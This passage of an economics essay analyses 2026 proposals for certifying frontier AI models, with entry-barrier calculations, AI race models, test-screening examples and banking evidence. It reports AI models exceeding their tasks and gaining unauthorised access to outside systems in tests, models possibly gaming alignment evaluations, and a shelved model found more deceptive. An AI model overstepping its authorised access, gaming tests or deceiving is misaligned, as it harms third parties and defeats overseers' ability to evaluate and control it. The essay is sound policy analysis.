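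Sacks seems to object more strongly to government control over AI than to large companies shaping the rules. According to Kahn, he saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation, although an industry-funded body gives incumbents more influence over the certifier than a federal agency would. He also has interests of his own as an investor in technology start-ups. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group that sympathises with him, reports that he thought Anthropic might be acting from ideology instead of a wish to shut out competitors.

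### What happened in Washington

For a few weeks in the summer, Hassabis's plan looked likely to succeed. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, which the SEC would supervise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea. The administration then circulated a draft executive order internally, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had hoped the regulator would be operating before the end of the year.

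On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that companies do not need a certificate to release a model and cannot have one revoked. The accord also mentions possible future laws. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

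The international plans made less progress. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had just agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. In November, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself without human control, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses, but any law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Previewing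 the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expected many of the proposals under discussion to struggle to become law.

The accord binds nobody, so it gives the companies no barrier to entry and creates no scarcity rent. It also gives the public little protection if a signatory stops cooperating. This outcome is closer to the weak regulation that the experts feared in 2024.

### What the proposals suggest about motives

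If companies want certification mainly for the scarcity rent, they would probably favour rules that burden newcomers, cover rivals' downloadable models and give incumbents influence over the certifier, and they would oppose additional certifiers. If they are sincerely worried about safety, they would probably accept costs themselves and support outside testers and exemptions for small developers. The table shows which of these positions each proposal matches.

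| | Altman 2023 | OpenAI and Google 2025 | Amodei June 2026 | Altman 2026 | Hassabis July 2026 | Amodei Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rent seeking predicts** | | | | | | |
| Burdens on newcomers | At the frontier | No | At the frontier | Probably | At the frontier | At the frontier |
| Coverage of downloadable rivals | If capable enough | Chinese models (OpenAI) | If above the threshold | Unclear | Yes, at the frontier | Unclear |
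| Influence over the certifier | No formal role | No certifier | No formal role | Unclear | Some | Some |
| Opposition to more certifiers | Not stated | Not stated | No, allows several | Unclear | One body, with outside auditors | Not stated |
| **Sincere concern predicts** | | | | | | |
| Costs on oneself | Yes | Few | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Exemptions for small developers | Yes | Lighter rules for all | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
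| Support for outside testers | Yes | Voluntary only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the 2026 proposals fit both lists, largely because of their thresholds. A threshold spares small developers, as a sincere company would want, but it also catches newcomers just as they start to threaten the leaders. Covering open models also fits both lists. A downloadable model with dangerous skills is at least as hard to control as a closed one, so a safety rule that left out open models would have a large gap, but the companies selling closed models would gain if open models disappeared.

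Hassabis wants the industry to provide substantial funding for testing. Extra testers hired with that money would shorten the wait for newcomers, so an incumbent that mainly wanted to keep them waiting would be unlikely to propose this. Google would benefit from the shorter wait too, as drug companies did from the fees they accepted in 1992. A flat fee would burden small developers most, as it did small makers of generic drugs.

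Amodei's June plan would let the government reverse a release, so Anthropic's existing products would be at risk along with its rivals' new ones. This is the opposite of grandfathering. Anthropic also admitted evaluators before anyone else had to, which is hard to explain as an attempt to exclude competitors, although the burden was probably small and the publicity useful.

The call for a slower pace is harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leader might well want a slowdown to preserve its position, but a company that had fallen behind could also gain by catching up, so almost anyone who proposed one could be suspected of self-interest. Altman and Musk responded favourably, though they would have had reason to object if the only effect were to protect Anthropic's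 lead. Their support fits either real concern about safety or the hope that all the leading companies would save money by competing less.

OpenAI's changes of position suggest a third motive. Companies may ask for the most favourable policy they think the government of the day will accept. OpenAI asked for licences when senators were interested in them, for lighter rules under an administration that disliked regulation, and for certification after officials had begun to intervene in releases. This motive would explain the timing better than greed or fear does, and it would make companies' public proposals a poor guide to what they would do once certified.

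The prediction about certifiers matters most for scarcity rents, but the public proposals provide little evidence about it. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei asks for a limit on the number of certifiers. The Business Software Alliance objected to California's framework because one state was acting alone, not because of the number of verifiers. Companies could oppose new certifiers in private meetings without saying so in their published essays. So far they have had little reason to, because they can sell frontier models in the United States without a certificate.

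## The safety case for a high barrier to deployment

A high barrier to deployment could be justified even if every company asking for one is acting out of greed. The main concern is harm to outsiders, since a frontier model could help cause a disaster so large that society should give up a lot of competition to make it slightly less likely. Competition might also make developers careless, in which case a fourth company entering the market would make the first three more dangerous. The argument depends on having a test that can tell safe models from unsafe ones and a way to stop people from getting the equivalent of a rejected model elsewhere. It also assumes that relying on a few providers isn't a serious danger in itself.

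### How small a risk cancels the gain from entry

In the earlier Cournot example, a fourth company raises total surplus by 91.125 a year. If a disaster would cost 1,000,000, the company's entry is a net loss when it adds more than 91.125/1,000,000, or about one in 11,000, to the yearly chance of disaster.

The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. A cost of 1,000,000 equals about 257 years of the surplus that the whole four-company market produces, so it represents something like an engineered pandemic. A disaster that cost 1,000, about a quarter of the market's yearly surplus, would have to become 9 percentage points more likely each year to cancel the gain. In the version where the companies' products differ, the gain was larger, at about 551, which raises the threshold for the large disaster to 0.055 percent.

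Nobody can measure such small risks directly. A certifier relying on experience alone would need about 33,000 company-years without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that a company adds less than a 0.009 percent risk of one a year. So it is reasonable to ask a newcomer for some other proof of safety. But the same calculation applies to the incumbents, who don't have 33,000 years of experience either.

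| Certificate | Gain in total surplus | Added yearly chance of disaster that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,037.5 | 0.30% |
| Second | 562.5 | 0.056% |
| Third | 196.875 | 0.020% |
| Fourth | 91.125 | 0.009% |

Suppose every company, however careful, adds 0.05 percent a year. Then both the third and fourth companies do more harm than good, so a regulator that refused the fourth certificate on these grounds should also withdraw one of the existing three.

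The threshold applies only to the risk the newcomer adds. A criminal who can already misuse one of three certified models gains little from a fourth with the same abilities and safeguards. A newcomer adds more risk if its model is more capable or easier to misuse, or if thieves could copy the model from a poorly secured data centre. A certifier can examine all of these factors, which are a better basis for a decision than the number of companies in the market.

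### What current models can do

The evidence that frontier models could do serious harm is strongest for cyberattacks. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. In April, the best model AISI had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, finished an easier 32-step network attack in only 3 of 10 attempts.

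These results overstate what a criminal could do with the public version. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real targets also vary in difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the slightly older GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

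The risk from a deployed model depends heavily on its safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. The real figure should be lower, because many tricks resemble one another and a company can close suspicious accounts. The AISI result still prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

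Some models have already affected outsiders during tests. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 AISI runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had misconfigured the simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

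These incidents support the premise that frontier models can cause external harm. They are weaker evidence for a barrier to sale, because such a barrier wouldn't have prevented them. Certification would require more tests of this kind, so a certifier would also need secure places to run them.

### Whether more competitors mean more corner-cutting

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

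A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. The rival's expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is above *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader therefore chooses:

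*s* = *d*/*e* (or 1, if *d*/*e* is greater than 1)

Suppose three companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If a fourth company enters with a capability of 0.8, it doesn't win the race, but it shrinks the lead to 0.1. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

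The next table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 80% |

Enmity matters more than the number of teams. A world with four teams that don't much mind losing to one another is far safer than one with two bitter rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors also found an exception in which extra teams make a disaster less likely. It occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins.

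The model assumes a single prize, a disaster that only the winner can cause, and no penalty for carelessness except the disaster itself. Today's AI companies instead share the market and release new models every few months. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that customers, courts and regulators can also give companies reasons to be careful, though these pressures may be too weak. In another model, from *To Regulate or Not* (2020) by The Anh Han and colleagues, companies that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense if the race can be won quickly, but if winning takes much longer, society benefits from more risk-taking under some conditions.

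Newcomers may have a particular reason to neglect safety. *Safety vs. Performance* assumes that they face less scrutiny than incumbents. Under its assumptions, a newcomer with limited training data can outperform an incumbent with unlimited data. This advantage disappears quickly as their safety requirements converge. For one realistic set of values, halving the difference between the requirements means that the newcomer needs almost eight times as much data. A common standard would therefore remove a reward for carelessness but make entry much harder.

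A common standard also changes the race. In the example, suppose a certifier blocks any AI with a safety level below 0.8. None of the three original companies can go below that level, so the leader can choose almost full safety and still win. When the fourth company arrives, the leader cuts its safety to about 0.9. The chance of disaster rises from about zero to about 10 percent, whereas without the standard it rises from 60 to 80 percent. The standard halves the danger that the newcomer adds and removes most of the total danger, without excluding any company.

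The racing argument still applies to precautions that go beyond the standard or that the test doesn't measure. These could still be important, because AI tests miss a lot. But the argument doesn't favour incumbents in particular. Without the standard, removing the company at 0.7 as well as the newcomer would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, so the model's logic leads to a monopoly.

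A company waiting for a certificate can still compete by training better models. If the certifier reviews applications in order of arrival, the company also has a reason to apply early, perhaps before it has finished its own safety work.

### Whether a test can separate safe models from unsafe ones

Suppose 100 companies each submit one model for certification, and 20 of the models are unsafe. A test rejects 80 percent of the unsafe models and 10 percent of the safe ones, so 4 unsafe and 72 safe models pass. About 5 percent of the models on sale are then unsafe. A certifier could instead set a stricter pass mark on the same test, which might reject 95 percent of the unsafe models but also half of the safe ones.

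| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Unsafe share of those on sale | Safe models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0 |
| Test | 4 | 72 | 5% | 8 |
| Stricter pass mark | 1 | 40 | 2% | 40 |
| Coin flip | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |

Certifying models by coin flip halves the number of sellers without making the average model any safer. It also halves the number of unsafe models, but customers will move to the remaining models, a fifth of which are unsafe. Incumbents would earn as much from a coin flip that kept out 50 rivals as from an accurate test that kept out the same number.

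The stricter pass mark keeps out three more unsafe models, but also 32 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if an unsafe model does more than about 11 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That could easily be true if an unsafe model might cause a catastrophe, so a high barrier can be right even if most of the models it rejects are safe. Here, 40 of the 59 rejected models are safe, and whatever incumbents earn from the absence of those 40 is scarcity rent.

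How well a real test would work depends on what the certifier is trying to detect. Tests of dangerous skills can separate models clearly, as Zero Energy separated Sol from Astra, but they still have weaknesses. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and found that models can do more when testers let them use more compute. A certifier with a small budget could therefore underestimate what a model can do for a well-funded attacker. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills models need for AI research are also becoming harder to test.

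Testing whether a model would act against its developer's wishes is much harder. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

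In terms of the screening example, METR would probably have passed these models, but it couldn't say what share of unsafe models the same evidence would catch. The main reason for passing them will also weaken as models improve. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

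Better access helps, but it conflicts with openness. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access to Anthropic similar to that of employees. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a fair concern, and the racing model supports it, since sharing the information would narrow the leader's advantage. But withholding the information also prevents a newcomer from learning from the evidence behind an incumbent's approval.

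METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a certifier will have trouble using it to decide who may sell.

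Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. If unsafe models behaved well during tests, the test in the example might reject only 10 percent of them, the same rate as for safe models. Of the 90 models that passed, 18 would be unsafe, the same 20 percent as before testing.

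One response to weak tests is to block new models until better tests exist. The block would be consistent if it also covered incumbents' next releases, and perhaps their current products. If it covered only new companies, customers would keep using models that had passed the same weak tests or none.

When tests can't establish whether a model is safe, the law has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A high barrier to deployment puts that burden on the developer. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress seems to have shifted more of it to the government. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill would override much of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal executive to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. A company hoping to profit from scarce certificates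 would have little reason to make models hard to block, although such a rule would also protect its own releases.

### Models that the barrier doesn't stop

A barrier to deployment protects the public only while people can't get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed ones.

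The gap may be wider for dangerous skills. In July, AISI found that two recent downloadable models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. In October, Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months.

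These delays matter because progress is fast. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model three months behind the leader can complete tasks about 64 percent as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 36 percent as long.

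Suppose a certifier blocks a closed model for nine months, and an equally capable downloadable model appears after three. For the last six months, the barrier doesn't protect anyone from an attacker willing to use the downloadable model. The attacker may prefer it, because no company can monitor its use and skilled users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but AISI found that while this safeguard is effective in models of proteins, it may not survive later retraining.

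Software companies could still use the first three months to fix the weaknesses that the new model can find, and the fixes would protect them from the downloadable model too. Leakage mainly weakens the case for long delays to models whose equivalents will soon be free. It doesn't undermine a barrier against dangers that only the most capable models pose, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

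A government could extend the barrier to downloadable models. Hospitals and businesses would obey, but criminals could keep using copies from abroad. Such a rule could remove the cheap competition that limits incumbents' rents without stopping the most dangerous users. The rule would protect the public better if it reached developers before they published the model, but the countries where they work would have to cooperate.

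### The dangers of depending on a few providers

A high barrier leaves customers with fewer providers, which creates risks of its own. Suppose each provider has an independent 2 percent chance each year of a serious failure, such as a security flaw that forces it to switch off its models.

| Providers | Chance that all fail in the same year | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
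| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002% | 7.8% |

Having more providers lowers the risk that every hospital loses its AI system at once, but most of that benefit comes from the second provider. A fourth adds almost nothing unless the failures have a common cause. More providers also raise the risk that a single flawed model helps start a pandemic. The table therefore gives a strong reason to avoid a monopoly but only a weak one to admit a fourth company.

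Enforcement is a stronger reason not to set the barrier too high for newcomers. A regulator would find it easier to punish an unsafe company if customers had somewhere else to go, so keeping newcomers out can also make the standard harder to enforce against incumbents. In the Cournot example, withdrawing one of three certificates costs society 196.875 a year and raises the price from 32.5 to 40. With four companies, withdrawing one costs only 91.125. Anthropic's customers had alternatives during the Fable suspension in June.

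A small number of companies is easier to supervise, as Carpenter and Ezell suggested for approval regulation in general. With three companies, a fixed team of evaluators can spend a third more time on each than it could with four. But these companies may also gain political influence over their supervisors, who may hesitate to act against a company whose model runs much of the economy.

### Why delay needs a separate argument

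External harm can justify rejecting a model that fails the test, but it doesn't by itself justify delaying one that would pass. Keeping the fourth company out for nine months costs society about 68 in surplus, three quarters of the annual 91.125. If its model then passes unchanged, the delay has prevented only the harm that a certified model would have done in those months. If that harm is greater than the lost surplus, the standard is too low, and the regulator should raise it for incumbents as well.

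Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody knows whether a model will pass until someone has tested it. This justifies the weeks evaluators spend testing the model, but not the months an application waits because the certifier has too few staff. While staff are scarce, a queue may be better than hurried reviews that let more unsafe models through, but this justifies the queue only until the certifier can hire more people.

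Competition between developers could be a separate reason for delay. If it makes them careless in ways that no test detects, slowing them down could reduce the danger even when every model passes. However, the delay would have to cover incumbents' new models too, because a rule that delays only newcomers lets incumbents keep competing with one another at the same pace.

Another reason for a high barrier is to give defenders time to prepare, which is the purpose of the trusted partners' early access under Executive Order 14409. A delay makes sense for the first model with a new and dangerous skill. By the time a fourth company offers the same skill, defenders have had time to prepare, so its model needs a shorter delay. A queue that lets incumbents through quickly and holds newcomers back instead gives the later models the longer delay.

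*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that use a person's account on a website, for example to compare products and book travel. The website may exclude such agents to protect security and privacy, or to protect its own business. Under the paper's proposed certification, the website could still refuse an agent that fails the safety requirements, but if an agent passes, the website couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. The paper's simulations are only illustrative, but the principle would suit frontier models. A company whose model passed could start selling at once, unless the government gave a reason for delay that applied equally to incumbents.

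## Whether protected profits make firms more careful

Scarce certificates could also make the companies that hold them safer. A company with a large protected profit has more to lose if the certifier withdraws its certificate, so it may refuse shortcuts that a less profitable company would take. In that case, issuing a fourth certificate would remove the scarcity rent but also weaken the incumbents' reason to be careful, even if no company is racing to be first.

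### How a high price can guarantee quality

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows when higher earnings are enough to keep a seller honest.

Suppose a good version of a product costs 10 to make and a bad one costs 6, and customers can't tell them apart until after they have paid. If a company ever sells the bad version, every customer hears about it and none comes back. Losing its customers doesn't deter a company from cheating if competition has pushed the price down to 10, because it makes no profit on the good version. It can sell the bad version, make 4 per unit until its customers leave, and give up no future profit when they do.

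At a price of 10.40, an honest company earns 0.40 per unit every year. At 10 percent interest, those future earnings are worth 4, which equals the saving from cheating, so at any higher price honesty is more profitable than cheating. The premium has to be larger if interest rates are higher or if a cheating company can quickly increase its sales.

The premium also attracts new companies. They can't win customers by charging less, because customers would expect a cheaper product to be worse. Instead, they spend money on, for example, advertising and expensive shops until the extra profit is gone. A company that sells 100 units a year at 10.40 earns a premium of 40, which would justify spending 400 at the start. It then earns only an ordinary return, but it would still lose the 400 by cheating, because it couldn't resell the advertising. Klein and Leffler's mechanism therefore needs a price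 above production cost, but not a limit on the number of sellers.

The argument that protected profits make firms more careful also relies on customers to punish a careless company, which works poorly when the harm falls on other people. Customers have little reason to leave an AI company whose model helped somebody attack a stranger, so the certifier would have to punish the company instead. Klein and Leffler note that a government enforcing a quality standard may still need companies to have something to lose. They suggest that this could come from restrictions on entry, minimum prices or a bond that a company forfeits if it breaks the rules.

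### What a certificate holder stands to lose

In the earlier Cournot example, a certificate is worth 5,062.5 if three companies have one and 3,240 if four do, at an interest rate of 10 percent. Suppose a company can save 200 by skipping some safety work. The certifier catches 5 percent of such shortcuts and permanently withdraws the certificate of any company it catches. The expected loss is 253 with three certified companies and 162 with four, so a company takes the shortcut only when four are certified.

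| Certified companies | Value of each certificate | Expected loss from a shortcut | Detection rate that would deter a saving of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,250 | 1,012.5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9,000 | 450 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 5,062.5 | 253 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3,240 | 162 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 2,250 | 112.5 | 8.9% |

Better detection can replace the lost profit as a deterrent. With four companies, the certifier would deter this shortcut by catching 6.2 percent of offenders instead of 5 percent. Better detection is the cheaper solution if it costs less than the 91.125 a year that society loses by keeping the fourth company out. Most of the deterrent also remains after the fourth company enters, because only 1,822.5 of the 5,062.5 is scarcity rent.

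The example assumes that the shortcut saves the same amount however much a company sells. If it instead saved 8.9 per unit sold in a year, a company with two rivals would save about 200 on its 22.5 units, but a company with three rivals would save about 160 on its 18 units. That is slightly less than the expected loss of 162, so the company with three rivals would refuse the shortcut too.

Deterrence also depends on what the certifier can withdraw. If it can withdraw approval only for a single model version, and profit from that version fades as quickly as assumed earlier, the company would lose only about 310 to 420. A 5 percent chance of that loss is an expected loss of about 16 to 21, which wouldn't deter a company that could save 200 by taking less care. The certifier could still assess each model separately, as long as it could suspend all of a company's models after a serious violation.

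A company with a valuable certificate still considers only its own losses. Suppose a shortcut saves it 300 but adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost society 1,000,000. The expected harm to society is 1,000, but the company would take the shortcut if its own expected loss were 253.

### What happened to banks when competition increased

Banks provide the best evidence on whether protected profits make companies more careful. When a bank makes a risky loan, its shareholders keep the profit if the loan succeeds, but deposit insurance covers much of the loss if the bank fails. An AI company that takes a shortcut on safety is in a similar position, since outsiders may bear most of the harm.

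Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that a bank loses its valuable charter, or licence, if it becomes insolvent, so extreme caution can be its best policy. The standard view, that insured banks could gain by taking big risks, ignored this loss.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance had worked well for decades but ran into trouble in the 1980s. Competition had increased and bank charters had become less valuable, so banks had less reason to avoid risk. Keeley's 1988 working paper tested this explanation on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Those with less valuable charters held less capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and had a higher risk of default.

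Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, studied more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They measured franchise value by comparing a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and risk by how much its share price fluctuated. A company whose franchise value equalled 5 percent of its assets had about 18 percent less risk than a similar one with none. Companies with higher franchise value held more capital and spread their lending across more types of borrower, but they didn't avoid risky loans.

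These results don't show that protection from competition made banks more careful. A bank can have a high franchise value because it is efficient or knows its borrowers well, and Demsetz and colleagues thought that such advantages had become more important than legal barriers by then. Good management may also make a bank both more profitable and more careful, without one causing the other.

*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) came closer to isolating the effect of competition. American states had long kept out banks from other states, and they lifted these restrictions at different times and for different partners. When California opened its market to Arizona banks, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north because they were closer to Arizona. The researchers could therefore compare banks in the same state and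 year, which rules out many other explanations.

The study covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. Moving a company from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised its risk by about 50 percent, whether measured by the ordinary movements of its share price or by its losses on the worst days. Competition reduced profits and charter values, as Keeley's explanation predicts. But it also led banks to lend more to new customers, whom they knew less well, so lower profits may explain only part of the additional risk.

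A much older case supports the same conclusion. In nineteenth-century America, opening a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 inhabitants required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) uses this threshold to study entry barriers. The published version reports that banks took more risk and were more likely to default where barriers were lower. They also lent more, and the local economy grew as a result, so some of the additional risk was worth taking. Because federal deposit insurance didn't exist yet, the findings suggest that competition can make banks riskier even without it.

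### Why some economists expect the opposite

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) called the evidence "mixed" and argued that less competition could make banks riskier. The standard theory had considered how banks compete for deposits. Boyd and de Nicoló added competition for borrowers, and Boyd (2007) explains that this one change reversed the theory's result.

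Suppose a borrower needs 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one always returns 120. The risky one returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise, in which case the borrower can't repay the loan. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the borrower 15 and the risky one 12.5 on average. At 15 percent, the safe project leaves 5 and the risky one 7.5. A bank that faces little competition can charge the higher rate, but its borrower then chooses the risky project, which might bankrupt them both.

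Like borrowers facing high interest rates, AI companies' customers could respond to high prices by taking more risk. If scarce certificates make approved models expensive, some customers will switch to cheap uncertified ones. The certified companies might then become more careful while the public faces more danger.

Other American evidence goes against Keeley. Jayaratne and Strahan report in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* that only 14 states let banks branch statewide in 1975, but all except three did by 1990. In related research, they found that banks' loan losses fell after states lifted branching restrictions, apparently because efficient banks took business from inefficient ones. Jiang and colleagues object that something else about those states could explain both the timing of the reforms and the lower losses. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that competition from deregulation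 between 1986 and 2014 led banks to aim for more capital.

*Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) may explain some of the disagreement. It found that valuable charters clearly restrained bank risk in the earlier part of the period from 1986 to 2003, but that the effect later weakened even though charters had become more valuable. By then, banks held more capital, and supervisors and investors were watching risk more closely. Protected profits therefore seem to restrain risk most where other safeguards are weak.

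On balance, the studies with the most convincing designs support Keeley, at least for lightly supervised banks. But they measure the risk that a bank fails or its shares fall, which differs from the harm an AI model might do to third parties.

### When losing a certificate is a believable threat

The argument for protected profits could be more relevant to AI because evaluators still have trouble detecting some of the most serious dangers. But poor detection also weakens the threat of losing those profits. In the example, if the certifier catches only 1 percent of shortcuts, a company with one of three certificates has an expected loss of about 51 from taking a shortcut, compared with a saving of 200. Only a monopolist would have enough at stake to refuse the shortcut.

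The certifier must also be willing to punish a company it catches, which is harder when customers have fewer other suppliers. Suppose it would always punish a company it caught if there were four in the market, but only half the time if there were three. The expected loss is then 162 with four companies and 127 with three, so adding the fourth makes the others more careful. The same is true whenever the certifier is less than 64 percent as likely to punish with three companies as with four.

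Banking regulators have had this problem with banks that are "too big to fail". A 1991 American law lets the government protect all of a failing bank's creditors if their losses would seriously harm the economy. Furlong and Kwan write that writing this power into law may have made investors more confident that the government would rescue very large banks. A dominant AI company could expect similar treatment. A regulator would find it even harder to punish three companies that had all taken the same shortcut, because withdrawing every certificate would leave customers with no approved supplier.

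A company that doesn't expect to be in business for long has little to lose from future punishment. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can keep a company honest when it knows it is in its last period of sales. An AI start-up about to run out of money could be in this position, as could a company that expects the next model to decide the competition.

### What AI companies have done without being forced

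Three AI companies held back or weakened a model for safety reasons in autumn 2026. That September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

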